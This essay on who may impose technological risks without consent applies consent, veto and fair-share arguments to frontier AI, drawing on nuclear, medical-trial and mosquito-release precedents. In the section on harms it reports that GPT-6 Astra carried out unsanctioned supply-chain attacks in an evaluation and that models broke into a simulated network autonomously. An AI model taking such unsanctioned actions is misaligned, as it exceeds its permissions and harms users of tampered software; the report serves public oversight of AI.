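# Representing people who bear technological risks they never agreed to, and what this means for frontier AI

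## Who bears the risk of frontier AI and who decides

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do most of that work. Their decisions can endanger people who never dealt with them and who may live in other countries or in later decades. The question of who may accept such dangers on other people's behalf is older than AI, and it was framed in a way that is still useful in an American court case about nuclear power.

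In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), the D.C. Circuit ruled on the government's programme for breeder reactors (nuclear plants that make new fuel as they run). In that ruling, Judge J. Skelly Wright quoted the legal scholar Harold Green, who had observed in 1968 that the sponsors of a technology weigh its benefits against its risks and then decide which risks they may ask the public to bear. Green said that "small closed circles of experts" made these decisions, and that they had their own stake in the technology's success. He asked "whether the public itself would be willing to assume these risks and burdens".

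Green thought the sponsors obviously cared about public welfare, and he did not accuse them of recklessness. But engineers can estimate a danger correctly without knowing whether the people who would live with it accept it. Some of those people could not have answered in 1973 because they had not been born. The Atomic Energy Commission expected about 600,000 cubic feet of high-level radioactive waste by 2000, and the waste would stay hazardous for hundreds of years.

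### Risks people choose and risks others choose for them

An imposed risk is a chance of harm that one party's decision creates for others who did not agree to it. A risk bearer is anyone exposed to an imposed risk, including foreigners and people not yet born. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts the danger from eating saturated fat, which people mostly choose, with the danger from a liquefied natural gas plant, which is mostly imposed on them.

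An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps show why imposing a risk should matter in addition to any harm that results. Someone drops a brick from a high building without checking whether anybody is below, and it hits nobody. Most people would still think the act wrong, and wrong in a different way from aiming the brick at a passer-by. Either judgement is hard to express in a calculation that records only outcomes and their probabilities, because it leaves out who exposed whom to the risk, with what intention, and whether the exposed person had accepted it.

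Payment can turn an imposed risk into an accepted one only if the people who bear the risk agree to the exchange. A worker who takes a higher wage for dangerous work has agreed to the risk and could have declined it. A gas company that builds a plant and then sends cheques to the neighbours has still imposed the risk on them, although compensating them is better than not doing so.

Whether sharing a risk justifies imposing it is harder to judge. Every driver endangers other road users without asking for their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such exposure can be acceptable as part of a fair exchange, in which one person may put a neighbour at some risk by driving and the neighbour may do the same in return. This is tolerable because both have the same permission. The decision-maker's own exposure to harm is not enough. A ship's captain who sails into a storm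 to save a day shares the danger with the passengers, but they still had no say. The head of an AI company would presumably suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, which is a reason to expect some care, but it does not give anyone else a say in the decision.

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) classifies people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide about it. One person can hold all three roles, as the driver does. In frontier AI, people hold different combinations of these roles. A developer's executives decide, profit and are exposed. An office worker who uses the company's chatbot benefits and is exposed. A patient whose hospital runs on software that a model can break into may only be exposed. Accepting a chatbot's terms of use changes little, because users can agree only for themselves and not for the patient.

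### The harms at issue

Misuse, loss of control and economic disruption are the main harms in dispute, and they fall on different people.

Misuse means using a model to do damage, and cyberattack is a well-measured case. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median run cost $168 in model usage. As recently as April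 2026, AISI was reporting the first model to get through its simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

The tests were run with the models' cyber safeguards switched off and the set-up was misconfigured, so they do not show what an ordinary customer could do. The safeguards reduce the danger but do not eliminate it. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into helping with forbidden work, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Further safeguards, such as closer monitoring of high-risk accounts, may catch some of the rest. OpenAI judged whether the remaining risk to other people was small enough. If it judged wrongly, the losses fall on the staff, customers or patients of whatever organisation an attacker picks, in any country.

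Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot readily correct it. The evidence so far comes largely from simulations. In September 2026 AISI published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others go on to install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Mild cases of such behaviour would harm the developer and the users of the affected software. In the extreme case, people would permanently lose the ability to direct very capable systems, which would affect everyone alive and everyone born later. Experts disagree sharply about how likely that is. Loss of control could also occur before a product launch, since a model can take unsanctioned actions while its developer is using it.

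Economic disruption differs from the other risks because models could cause it by working exactly as intended. It would hurt people whose skills lose their market value and the towns that depend on their wages. It is debatable whether this is an imposed risk in the same sense, because market economies have always let firms ruin competitors, and whole trades, without their consent. Someone who accepts that practice may still object to the scale of disruption from AI, but that objection is more about the size of the harm than the lack of consent.

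### Six decisions

"Deciding about AI" covers several distinct choices, and different people make them.

1. Starting a large training run, the long computation that produces a new model. The developer's management decides, and in the United States it needs no federal licence to begin.
2. Using a model inside the company, including for AI research. The developer decides, largely under rules it has written for itself.
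3. Releasing the model. The developer decides, though a government may step in.
4. Setting the level of danger that triggers a stop. Each developer draws its own line and judges whether a model has crossed it.
5. Siting data centres. Developers and their partners pick the place, and local planning authorities and power utilities usually have to agree.
6. Setting the pace of the whole field. Nobody decides this; it results from what rival companies and governments do.

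Governments have been most active on the release of models, and events in the United States in June 2026 show how unsettled the arrangement is. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on new models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that companies may give the federal government access to a model up to 30 days before wider release. Participation is voluntary, and the order contains no licensing or permit requirement (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). PBS reports that Trump called off a signing in May over an earlier draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

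Ten days after the signing, the same government forced two Anthropic models off the market. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from the company's newest systems, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). By 1 July, Anthropic had restored worldwide access to one of them, Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government did not disclose the order (Just Security, 2026, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). The government could therefore stop a release from outside the company, but the public, at home or abroad, had no formal part in the decisions to stop or restart access and could not read the reasons for them.

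The choice of a danger threshold gets less attention than the decision to release a model, but it arguably matters more because it fixes in advance what will count as too risky. Risk managers call this step setting criteria. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places it in the planning stage, where an organisation also decides which kinds of harm to emphasise and whom to involve. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. According to OODA Loop, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, by itself, develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws across many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out an entire attack on a well-defended target given only a high-level goal. The framework calls for stronger safeguards at this level, both during development and before release. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2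 Astra the Critical rating and launched it in November 2026, so crossing the threshold led to extra precautions but no lasting halt. AISI said its own results support the rating, which provides an outside check on the measurement, but OpenAI chose where to set the threshold and what would follow from crossing it.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the pace of frontier AI should slow, but neither can slow it alone. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, explain why with Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. A party of hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them keep their posts, while each can catch a hare alone, which is a poorer but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag but will go after a hare on losing faith in the others. The stag stands for AI development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare for the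 lead that one company gains by racing on. The American and Chinese governments face the same choice, and American companies cite the race with China as a reason against binding rules at home. If the parable fits, every participant could want a slower pace and still not get it. It may not fit, because a government might prefer a decisive lead over its rival to a safe, shared slowdown.

### Information, a hearing, a vote, a veto

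In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore observes that tech leaders keep saying "we" must decide AI's future. For any particular person, this could mean receiving any of four things.

A person with information knows what somebody plans to do and what may result. They can protest, move house or hire a lawyer, but nobody has to listen. A hearing requires the decision maker to consider the person's view before acting, and sometimes to answer it in writing, but the plan may still go ahead unchanged. With a vote, the person's choice counts alongside other people's under a fixed rule, and they may lose. With a veto, one person's refusal is enough to stop the plan.

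Groups as well as individuals can hold a veto, a vote or a right to be heard, which is a common source of confusion. A town may have a veto over a project while each resident has only a vote on how the town uses it, so a resident who objected can still be exposed to the project's risks with the town's consent. A vote is binding if the law requires the decision maker to carry out the result. If a government may ignore a referendum, the voters legally have only a hearing, with a count of how many people took each side.

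The American executive order of June 2026 offers the federal government information if companies choose to supply it, while that month's export-control directive worked as a veto held by that government. The public got some information from test results and press reports. The judges in the breeder reactor case called full disclosure "a means of answering" Green's question. But Green had asked what the public was willing to accept, and disclosing a document doesn't record whether its readers accept the risk.

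### Four mechanisms and a rival view

Medical research starts from informed consent, which is permission freely given by someone who understands what is proposed. When a study affects a whole community, researchers may also ask the community for its views (community consultation) or seek its permission through a vote, a council or recognised leaders (community consent).

Environmental review requires an authority to publish an environmental impact statement, which sets out the likely effects of a planned action and the alternatives to it. American federal agencies have had to publish these statements for their major actions since 1970, and the breeder reactor ruling applied the duty to a technology still under development.

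A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot, a method called sortition, to resemble the population. Its members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Landemore and Tang propose an assembly to consider the pace of frontier AI, which would represent humanity at large and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

A guardian for future generations is a person or office whose job is to speak for people not yet born. Nobody can ask them what they want, so the guardian has to argue from their likely interests.

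Critics of all these proposals argue that a country with elections already has a way to represent people who bear these risks, because voters choose a government and the government can regulate, tax or forbid what AI companies do. They add that voters can remove a government that gets this wrong but cannot vote out an assembly drawn by lot or an appointed guardian.

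## The case for requiring consent, and the problem of the veto

The strictest answer to Harold Green's question is that nobody may put another person at serious risk without that person's permission. Medicine already comes close to this rule. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against her will does wrong, even if the operation goes well and every doctor in the hospital thought she needed it. Philosophers have been trying to apply the rule outside medicine since the 1980s. John Simmons wrote about consent in land-use planning in 1987, and Shrader-Frechette wrote about consent to nuclear waste disposal in 1993. Critics of the AI companies now make a similar demand.

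### From harm to risk

The argument has five premises.

1. People have a right that others not do them serious harm, such as killing them.
2. The right also covers a serious risk of such harm, whether or not the harm follows.
3. A person's consent can make it permissible to expose that person to the risk.
4. Consent counts only if the person is competent, understands the proposal and agrees voluntarily.
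5. Most of the people whom frontier AI endangers have given no such consent.

The conclusion is that developers are wronging those people now, even if every model they build turns out to be harmless.

Few people would dispute the premise about harm. The idea that valid consent can make an impermissible act permissible is also "nearly universally accepted," according to *Consent and Normativity*. The conditions for valid consent come from medicine, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives them in much the same terms. Extending the premise from harm to risk is harder to defend.

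The brick that falls from a high building and hits nobody suggests that taking a risk can be wrong even when it harms no one. In a similar case from Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), an engineer lets a very heavy transport cross an unreinforced bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. The transport gets across, but hardly anyone would say the engineer acted rightly.

Unlike those examples, Hansson's case of a gas leak in a chemical factory shows how a risk might wrong a particular person. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will then have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, and venting the gas means 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, out of fairness. Citing Judith Thomson's essay *Imposing Risk*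 (1985), Hansson points out that risks do not simply exist, since people take them, run them or impose them. If the repairman volunteered, much of the difficulty would go away. But the neighbours also have a claim to be asked, and nobody has time to ask 10,000 people.

Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. As Häggström recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), three of them investigated and found ignition very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling for further work. The test went ahead anyway. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, so in one sense nobody was ever in danger. Anyone who accepts the consent argument has to say that the people in charge still wronged everyone alive, because they could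 not yet rule out the danger and did not ask for anyone's consent. That verdict sounds odd, but perhaps no odder than blaming an engineer for not making sure a bridge was safe, even if the bridge held.

Nozick asked how small a chance of harm must be before the right against imposed risk no longer applies, and he found no principled cut-off. He raised the question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a minimal state on the basis of individual rights. People in the rights tradition hold that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so they cannot easily say that some chance of grave harm is too small to count. But without a cut-off, nobody could permissibly drive through a town. Hansson therefore treats freedom from imposed risk as a right that holds unless something overrides it, and asks what can do so.

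Even a tiny probability of killing everyone implies many expected deaths. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he doubts that such a calculation can settle the matter alone when the probability is minute and the loss enormous. He also reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole, and warns against applying such a figure to each new model. At 2% per release, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly under one half (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49). On the consent argument, Aaronson may accept that risk for himself, but neither he nor a chief executive who agrees with him may impose it on other people.

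### Consent as a demand on AI companies

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump a bridge that is opening, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has by Häggström's account asked few or none of the eight billion people whom a sufficiently dangerous model could kill. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes Altman as saying that if he weren't involved he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" The computer scientist Stuart Russell also blames governments, which he says let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Fortune (2026) reports.

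The best-known version of the demand is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Superintelligence here means AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories call for a ban on developing it until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that this will be done "safely and controllably". They include people who agree on little else, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The institute's website has shown more than 71,000 signatures.

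The two conditions are separate, so a developer would still need the public's agreement even if every scientist judged its superintelligence safe. This is Green's point about the difference between accepting a risk and measuring it. But buy-in is looser than consent, and the statement leaves open how many people must agree, in which countries, and how anyone would find out. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the institute's own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% favoured the status quo. Hardin (2026), writing for the institute, concludes that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in. The poll is decent evidence that the people it covered have not given permission, but it doesn't show what would count as permission.

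Mowshowitz also records the objections. Dean Ball, a policy writer, argues that only some form of global coordination could enforce the ban, and that a body strong enough to do it might be worse than the danger. Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, answers that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replies that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. That seems correct, but people can still refuse something before they know how to stop it. One of Mowshowitz's readers asks whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, would have passed the two tests. Probably none would, but a mobile phone cannot cause human extinction.

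Mowshowitz reads the statement as a fairly narrow demand on developers. They could keep building and selling ordinary AI but would have to avoid any step with a substantial chance of creating a superintelligence. How much of their work that would stop depends on how close they are to creating one, which the companies are better placed to know than anyone else.

Some people say the public has already consented by using the products. ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The journalist Sigal Samuel, in *Objection 1* (2024), replies that consent must be informed, and that much of the public knows little about the downsides of these systems. Samuel adds that people often use a technology because they fear falling behind at work. That reasoning would also imply that people who take jobs because they need the money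 don't consent, yet the law treats their contracts as voluntary.

Samuel's argument is stronger on what the users agreed to. Someone who has a chatbot correct her grammar has not accepted a project to build machines that surpass human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people consent to an act under a certain description, so a man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for another purpose. *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (O'Neill 2001) argues for a related reason that informed consent can justify only a limited amount. A company that wanted its users' agreement to the larger project would have to ask for it separately and let them keep the grammar checker if they said no. Even then, about seven billion people who do not use ChatGPT would not have consented.

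### Why the clinic is a poor model for groups

Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent cannot work for groups as it does for individual patients. One reason is that nobody can list everyone whose consent is needed. A surgeon knows which patient to ask, but a developer that releases a model able to break into company networks cannot name the hospital an attacker will pick, let alone its patients. This problem shrinks as the danger grows. If a model could kill everyone, everyone alive belongs on the list, and only people not yet born are missing from it.

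Informed consent also gives each person a veto. In medicine, one patient with no training can overrule any number of experts. This is tolerable partly because a patient who refuses an operation leaves the next patient free to have it, whereas someone who vetoes a power station or a training run decides for everyone else too. Hansson does not think weakening the veto would make informed consent workable in such cases. In a passage Häggström quotes, he objects that anything less "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" and should not be called informed consent.

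Hansson gave most weight to when people have their say. Patients usually accept or refuse a treatment someone else has already designed. If the public comes in at the same stage, it can approve or reject a finished plan but cannot help work out the alternatives. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, explains why this matters less in medicine. Most patients share the doctor's aim, which is health, so consent mainly has to protect them from deception and coercion. People disagree much more about what a technology is for. Opponents of 3G phone masts dismissed them as "games-antennas for addicted consumers", a complaint that no safety data could have answered. Asveld concludes that technology needs a more extensive procedure than medicine does, and one that gives each individual less power to decide the outcome.

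An AI developer that took this objection seriously would consult people before a large training run instead of asking them to approve a finished model. Before training, they could still ask what the model was for and whether a narrower one would be enough.

### The arithmetic of refusal

If each of *N* people refuses with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected number of vetoes is *Np*, and the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly e^(−*Np*). In a village of 300 people where each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing, the chance of unanimous agreement is about 74%. In a town of 10,000 with the same refusal rate, the expected number of vetoes is ten, and the chance of unanimous agreement is about one in 22,000.

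If only one in a million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people refused, about 8,200 people would veto a risk to everybody. For unanimity to have an even chance, the refusal rate would have to be about one in 12 billion, which is fewer than one person on Earth. That figure assumes people decide independently, but campaigners would persuade others to refuse. Some people might also refuse in order to be paid to change their minds, because a veto over a project worth billions would be valuable.

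Hansson applies the same reasoning to everyday life. If one neighbour can veto the other's driving, and the other can veto the first's coal heating, the result is "a society of stalemates". Doing nothing also doesn't always keep people safe. Aaronson defends his 2% partly by arguing that humanity faces other threats to its survival, which AI might help it escape.

A defender of consent could accept all this and keep the veto for the gravest risks. Cars and coal stoves endanger a few people at a time, most of whom also benefit from cars and heating. Letting 8,200 objectors stop a project that might kill everyone is much less absurd. For a developer, the rule would amount to a ban on any project that dangerous. But someone would have to decide which projects are that dangerous, and developers and their critics disagree about this.

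### Ways round the veto

People give tacit consent by joining in or staying, as a diner who orders a meal agrees to pay for it. This consent is meaningful only if they could have declined. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) describes the people who live inside AI companies' ecosystems as having "no exit and no voice". The phrase is a little strong for a chatbot, since a user can close the account. It is accurate for loss of control over an AI system, because nobody can move to a country that an uncontrolled system could not affect. A developer could offer an exit from its products and perhaps from its use of personal data, but not from dangers of that kind.

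Hypothetical consent asks what people would agree to under fair conditions. But, as Hansson notes, reasonable people follow different rules for choosing under uncertainty. John Rawls thought that people who did not know their own place in society would choose the arrangement with the least bad worst outcome. John Harsanyi thought they would choose the one with the best average result. People following Rawls's rule would reject a project with a 98% chance of great prosperity and a 2% chance of extinction, while people following Harsanyi's might accept it if the prosperity were great enough. If everyone is assumed to follow one rule, that rule determines the answer and the imagined agreement adds nothing. Hypothetical consent would also constrain a developer very little, because the developer could decide both the terms and whether people would accept them.

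A developer could buy insurance against a hospital's losses from a cyberattack, or pay into a fund for workers who lose their jobs, but after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate. Nozick mostly discussed compensation for people whom a ban restricts. He held that the dominant protective agency, his forerunner of the state, may stop people from enforcing their rights by risky private means. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he thought such a prohibition requires compensation. An AI company might claim the same if a government halted its training run. But Nozick had in mind bans on ordinary activities, such as stopping a person with epilepsy from driving. He did not extend the duty to someone who plays Russian roulette on strangers, so if Russell's comparison is fair, the public would owe the company nothing.

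Häggström prefers to replace the individual veto with majority consent. He still thinks that AI companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent", and he wants it to come from elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters know the subject well. In August 2025 he saw neither condition met. A developer bound by this standard would have to wait for such an election, and none has been scheduled.

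Even after such a vote, it would be odd to call the result consent. *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* discusses public health measures that cover a whole group, including members who disagree and cannot opt out. Those who agree cannot give permission for those who refuse. If 64% of the world's population accepted a risk, nearly three billion people would still bear it without having agreed. The majority may have the authority to bind them, but showing this takes an argument about democracy rather than consent. Giving more weight to the votes of people with more to lose could help the neighbours of a data centre, but it would change little for a risk of extinction, because everybody could lose their life.

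### Fair shares in place of permission

Hansson's own proposal is to require fairness instead of permission. He reaches it by revising simpler rules. Risk analysts commonly accept a risk if its total benefits exceed its total harms, which would allow a factory to make its neighbours ill as long as the rest of the country gained enough. Requiring every risk to benefit each person exposed to it would stop nearly all traffic, since a stranger's driving does nothing for a pedestrian. Letting people exchange the same risk, as drivers do, would permit cars but not the less direct exchanges of an industrial economy, in which two people each live beside the factory that makes the other's goods.

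Hansson looks at the whole system of risks and benefits and asks whether it leaves each person better off. He also requires that the risks and benefits be shared fairly. Otherwise, a society could give all the dangerous work to a lower class that was barely better off than it would be outside society, while a protected upper class did very well. The resulting rule, which he calls preliminary, allows one person to endanger another only within a fair system of shared risks and benefits that leaves the endangered person better off.

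Under this rule, an AI developer would have to justify the risk to particular people, and total gains in medicine or productivity would not be enough. It would have to show that a patient whose hospital runs vulnerable software and a translator who has lost her work to the model each get a fair share of the benefits. Some of these people may well come out ahead, for example through cheaper medical care. But the rule doesn't limit the risk, so a large enough benefit, fairly shared, could in principle justify a sizeable chance of extinction. A company could also conclude that it had met the rule without asking the patient or the translator anything. Unless someone outside the company judges whether it has, Green's complaint about closed circles of experts still applies.

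### Workers and buyers

Hansson allowed that a company can still seek informed consent from individual employees and customers. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, examine this exception for nanomaterials, which are engineered at a minute scale and have poorly understood health effects. They answer the objection that nobody can give informed consent to an unknown danger by arguing that volunteers in drug trials also face much uncertainty, and researchers can tell them so. They also quote Shrader-Frechette's view that government has a duty to "help citizens attain their rights to free informed consent" to these risks.

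They argue that the quality of consent depends on how much the person relies on whoever creates the risk, how close the two are, and whether the two want the same things. Workers rely on their employer for both wages and information, and may accept a danger out of loyalty or to keep a valuable job. Buyers can usually walk away more easily, but they often buy through a reseller from a company they never meet, and that company has no reason to tell them about a safer rival product.

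AI developers could apply the principle of consent without asking everyone in the world. Employees who work with unreleased models could have the right to refuse an assignment without losing their jobs, and could learn about its dangers from someone other than the manager who needs the work done. A hospital that buys a model could see the safety tests the model failed as well as those it passed. Testers hired through an agency on short contracts would probably need the most protection, because they depend on the work and have had little time to learn whom to trust.

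## Community consent in medical research and field trials

A patient who is bleeding to death cannot consent to an experiment, and her relatives may not arrive in time to consent for her. If researchers could never enrol such patients, doctors would go on using emergency treatments that nobody had properly tested. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, therefore allowed some emergency trials without consent. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) calls this a "narrow exception" and sets many conditions for it.

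### The American rule for emergency research

The decision belongs to an institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee that must approve research on people at an American hospital or university. The eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (21 CFR 50.24) requires the board to find and record six things.

1. The patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and a trial is necessary to learn what works.
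2. Consent is not feasible. The patients are too ill to give it, treatment must start before a legal representative could answer, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify future patients in advance.
3. The patients themselves stand to benefit. Animal and other earlier studies must support this, and the risks must be reasonable compared with those of the condition and its usual treatment.
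4. Researchers could not practicably carry out the trial without the exception.
5. The researchers have worked out how long the treatment can wait and still help, and will use that time to try to reach a representative and ask for consent.
6. A consent form and procedure are ready for cases where the patient or a representative can answer.

Before the trial, the researchers or the board must also consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come. The researchers must publicly disclose the plan, its risks and its expected benefits, and afterwards publish the results and the patients' demographics. An independent committee must monitor the data. If no legal representative is available, researchers must try to give another family member the chance to object. Patients who recover can leave the trial without penalty.

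None of this gives the community a vote. The rule sets no minimum level of community support, so a board could approve a trial that most people at the public meetings had opposed. A physician who is not otherwise involved in the trial must agree with the board's findings and can therefore block it, which the community cannot do. Opposition can still matter, because the board may refuse a trial over "other relevant ethical concerns". The sponsor must then report the refusal to the FDA and to any other board reviewing a substantially equivalent study, so it cannot take the same plan to a more lenient hospital without that hospital's board learning of the refusal.

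Hansson objects that nobody can list the people whose consent a technology needs. Here, that same difficulty is a condition for using the exception. But an emergency patient receives an experimental treatment that may save her life, while a patient whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack gets nothing comparable from the model's release. A developer therefore could not meet the third condition by pointing to benefits for other people.

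### PolyHeme

Northfield Laboratories, an American company, relied on the exception to test PolyHeme, a blood substitute made from human haemoglobin and compatible with every blood type. The trial ran at 29 urban trauma centres and enrolled 714 injured patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Ambulance crews gave each patient either PolyHeme or a salt solution, assigned at random. Patients in the salt-solution group could receive donated blood as soon as they reached hospital. Those in the PolyHeme group could continue to receive the substitute in hospital, up to six units in the first 12 hours, before being given any donated blood.

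Lepley, writing for Virginia Commonwealth University, one of the trial sites, reports that 46 of 349 PolyHeme patients died, compared with 36 of 365 in the other group. In the published analysis, 13.4% of PolyHeme patients and 9.6% of the others died within 30 days, a difference that chance could explain. Serious complications affected 40% of PolyHeme patients and 35% of the others. The trial's investigators concluded that the substitute would be useful where blood was needed but unavailable. The FDA declined to approve it in 2009.

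The strongest ethical complaint concerned the hospital stage. The rule requires that the usual treatment be unsatisfactory. This was arguably true in ambulances, which carried no blood, but hospitals had blood. In a 2006 open letter to ethics boards, Kenneth Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson argued that the exception therefore could not cover patients once they had arrived at the hospital. Community consultation was a poor safeguard against this problem, because someone at a public meeting would have had to distinguish the two stages and know how the rule applied to each. Residents could opt out by wearing a bracelet, but only if they had heard of the trial before they were injured.

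### Permission for a group and consent from its members

A cluster randomised trial assigns whole villages, schools or hospitals to one treatment or another. For example, a health service might introduce a new infection-control routine at half its hospitals and compare them with the rest. The Ottawa Statement, ethical guidance that Charles Weijer and colleagues published in 2012, covers who can agree to such a trial.

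The Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials counts people as research participants if researchers treat them, interact with them to collect data, hold identifiable private data on them, or deliberately alter their surroundings as part of the experiment. It requires researchers to get these people's informed consent unless an ethics committee waives it, which the committee may do only if the study would otherwise be infeasible and poses no more than minimal risk. A gatekeeper, such as a village chief or hospital director, can permit the group to take part if they have legitimate authority over it, but cannot consent on behalf of its members.

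The distinction between an institution's permission and a patient's consent would be useful to an AI company that wants to try out a model in a hospital. The director can agree to have the software in the building, but that permission doesn't cover a patient whose treatment the software will influence.

### Measuring approval of mosquito releases

Researchers who release mosquitoes cannot keep them away from people who object. The World Health Organization's guidance therefore treats individual consent as unsuitable for an open release of genetically modified mosquitoes, except where researchers collect samples or data from people. It calls for "community authorisation". But *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* (Thizy, Pare Toe et al., 2021) points out that nobody has settled what community authorisation means or how to obtain it.

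The World Mosquito Program began with something close to individual consent. It releases mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them worse at transmitting dengue. According to *Factors influencing community engagement approaches used in Aedes aegypti management in Cairns*, staff spent two years consulting people in two Australian suburbs before the first releases in 2011, and decided to ask each household for written consent. *Establishment of wMel Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes* reports that they left out the homes of the few people who declined. Those homes had no release containers in their gardens, but mosquitoes released nearby could still fly in.

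For larger populations the programme turned to what it calls the Public Acceptance Model, which combines publicity, a sample survey, a system for answering complaints and a reference group of local people. Simmons, Donald and colleagues (2024), in *Successful introgression of wMel Wolbachia into Aedes aegypti populations*, describe its use in Fiji, Vanuatu and Kiribati, where the planned release areas held 464,276 people. Interviewers called at every fifth house from random starting points and questioned one person in each. They asked whether the person had heard of the programme. They then explained it, and asked whether he or she approved of releasing mosquitoes "with good bacteria to reduce dengue". The results just before the releases were:

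| Area | People questioned | Approved | Had heard of the programme |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suva, Fiji | 405 | 98% | 42% |
| Nadi, Fiji | 319 | 97% | 87% |
| Lautoka, Fiji | 217 | 96% | 63% |
| Kiribati | 299 | 95% | 64% |
| Vanuatu | 305 | 93% | 56% |

In an earlier survey in Suva, before the publicity campaign, 98% approved of the programme although only 27% had heard of it. Most of those who approved must have learned about it minutes earlier from the interviewer, who mentioned its benefit, so their approval is weak evidence of an informed decision. The Nadi result is better evidence because approval was just as high there and nearly everyone knew about the programme. Even so, if the Vanuatu survey was representative, the 7% who did not approve would correspond to about 4,300 of the 61,297 people in the release area. They had no way to opt out of the release, although they could refuse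 to host a trap.

The programme uses one broad method but has no single threshold for going ahead. In an evaluation of its work in Vietnam, Action on Poverty (2026) gives a criterion of 60% acceptance on signed consent forms, plus endorsement from local leaders. In the Pacific countries, including Fiji, the reference group had to endorse the release, which gave local representatives a veto. *Effectiveness of Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments in reducing the incidence of dengue* reports that in Niterói, Brazil, the reference groups were advisory and a company surveyed 3,485 passers-by in busy public places. In Kiribati, the programme and its local partners chose the members of the reference group, so even a well-chosen group was not fully independent of the people seeking its permission.

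### County and neighbourhood in the Florida Keys

On 8 November 2016, residents of the Florida Keys voted on a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes. The British company Oxitec planned to release three million males on Key Haven, an island community of about 1,000 people. Nearly all the males' offspring would die young, which was meant to reduce the species that carries Zika and dengue. Key Haven's voters rejected the trial by 419 to 224, but voters across Monroe County, which includes Key Haven, approved it by 23,218 to 16,912 (Roen, *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*).

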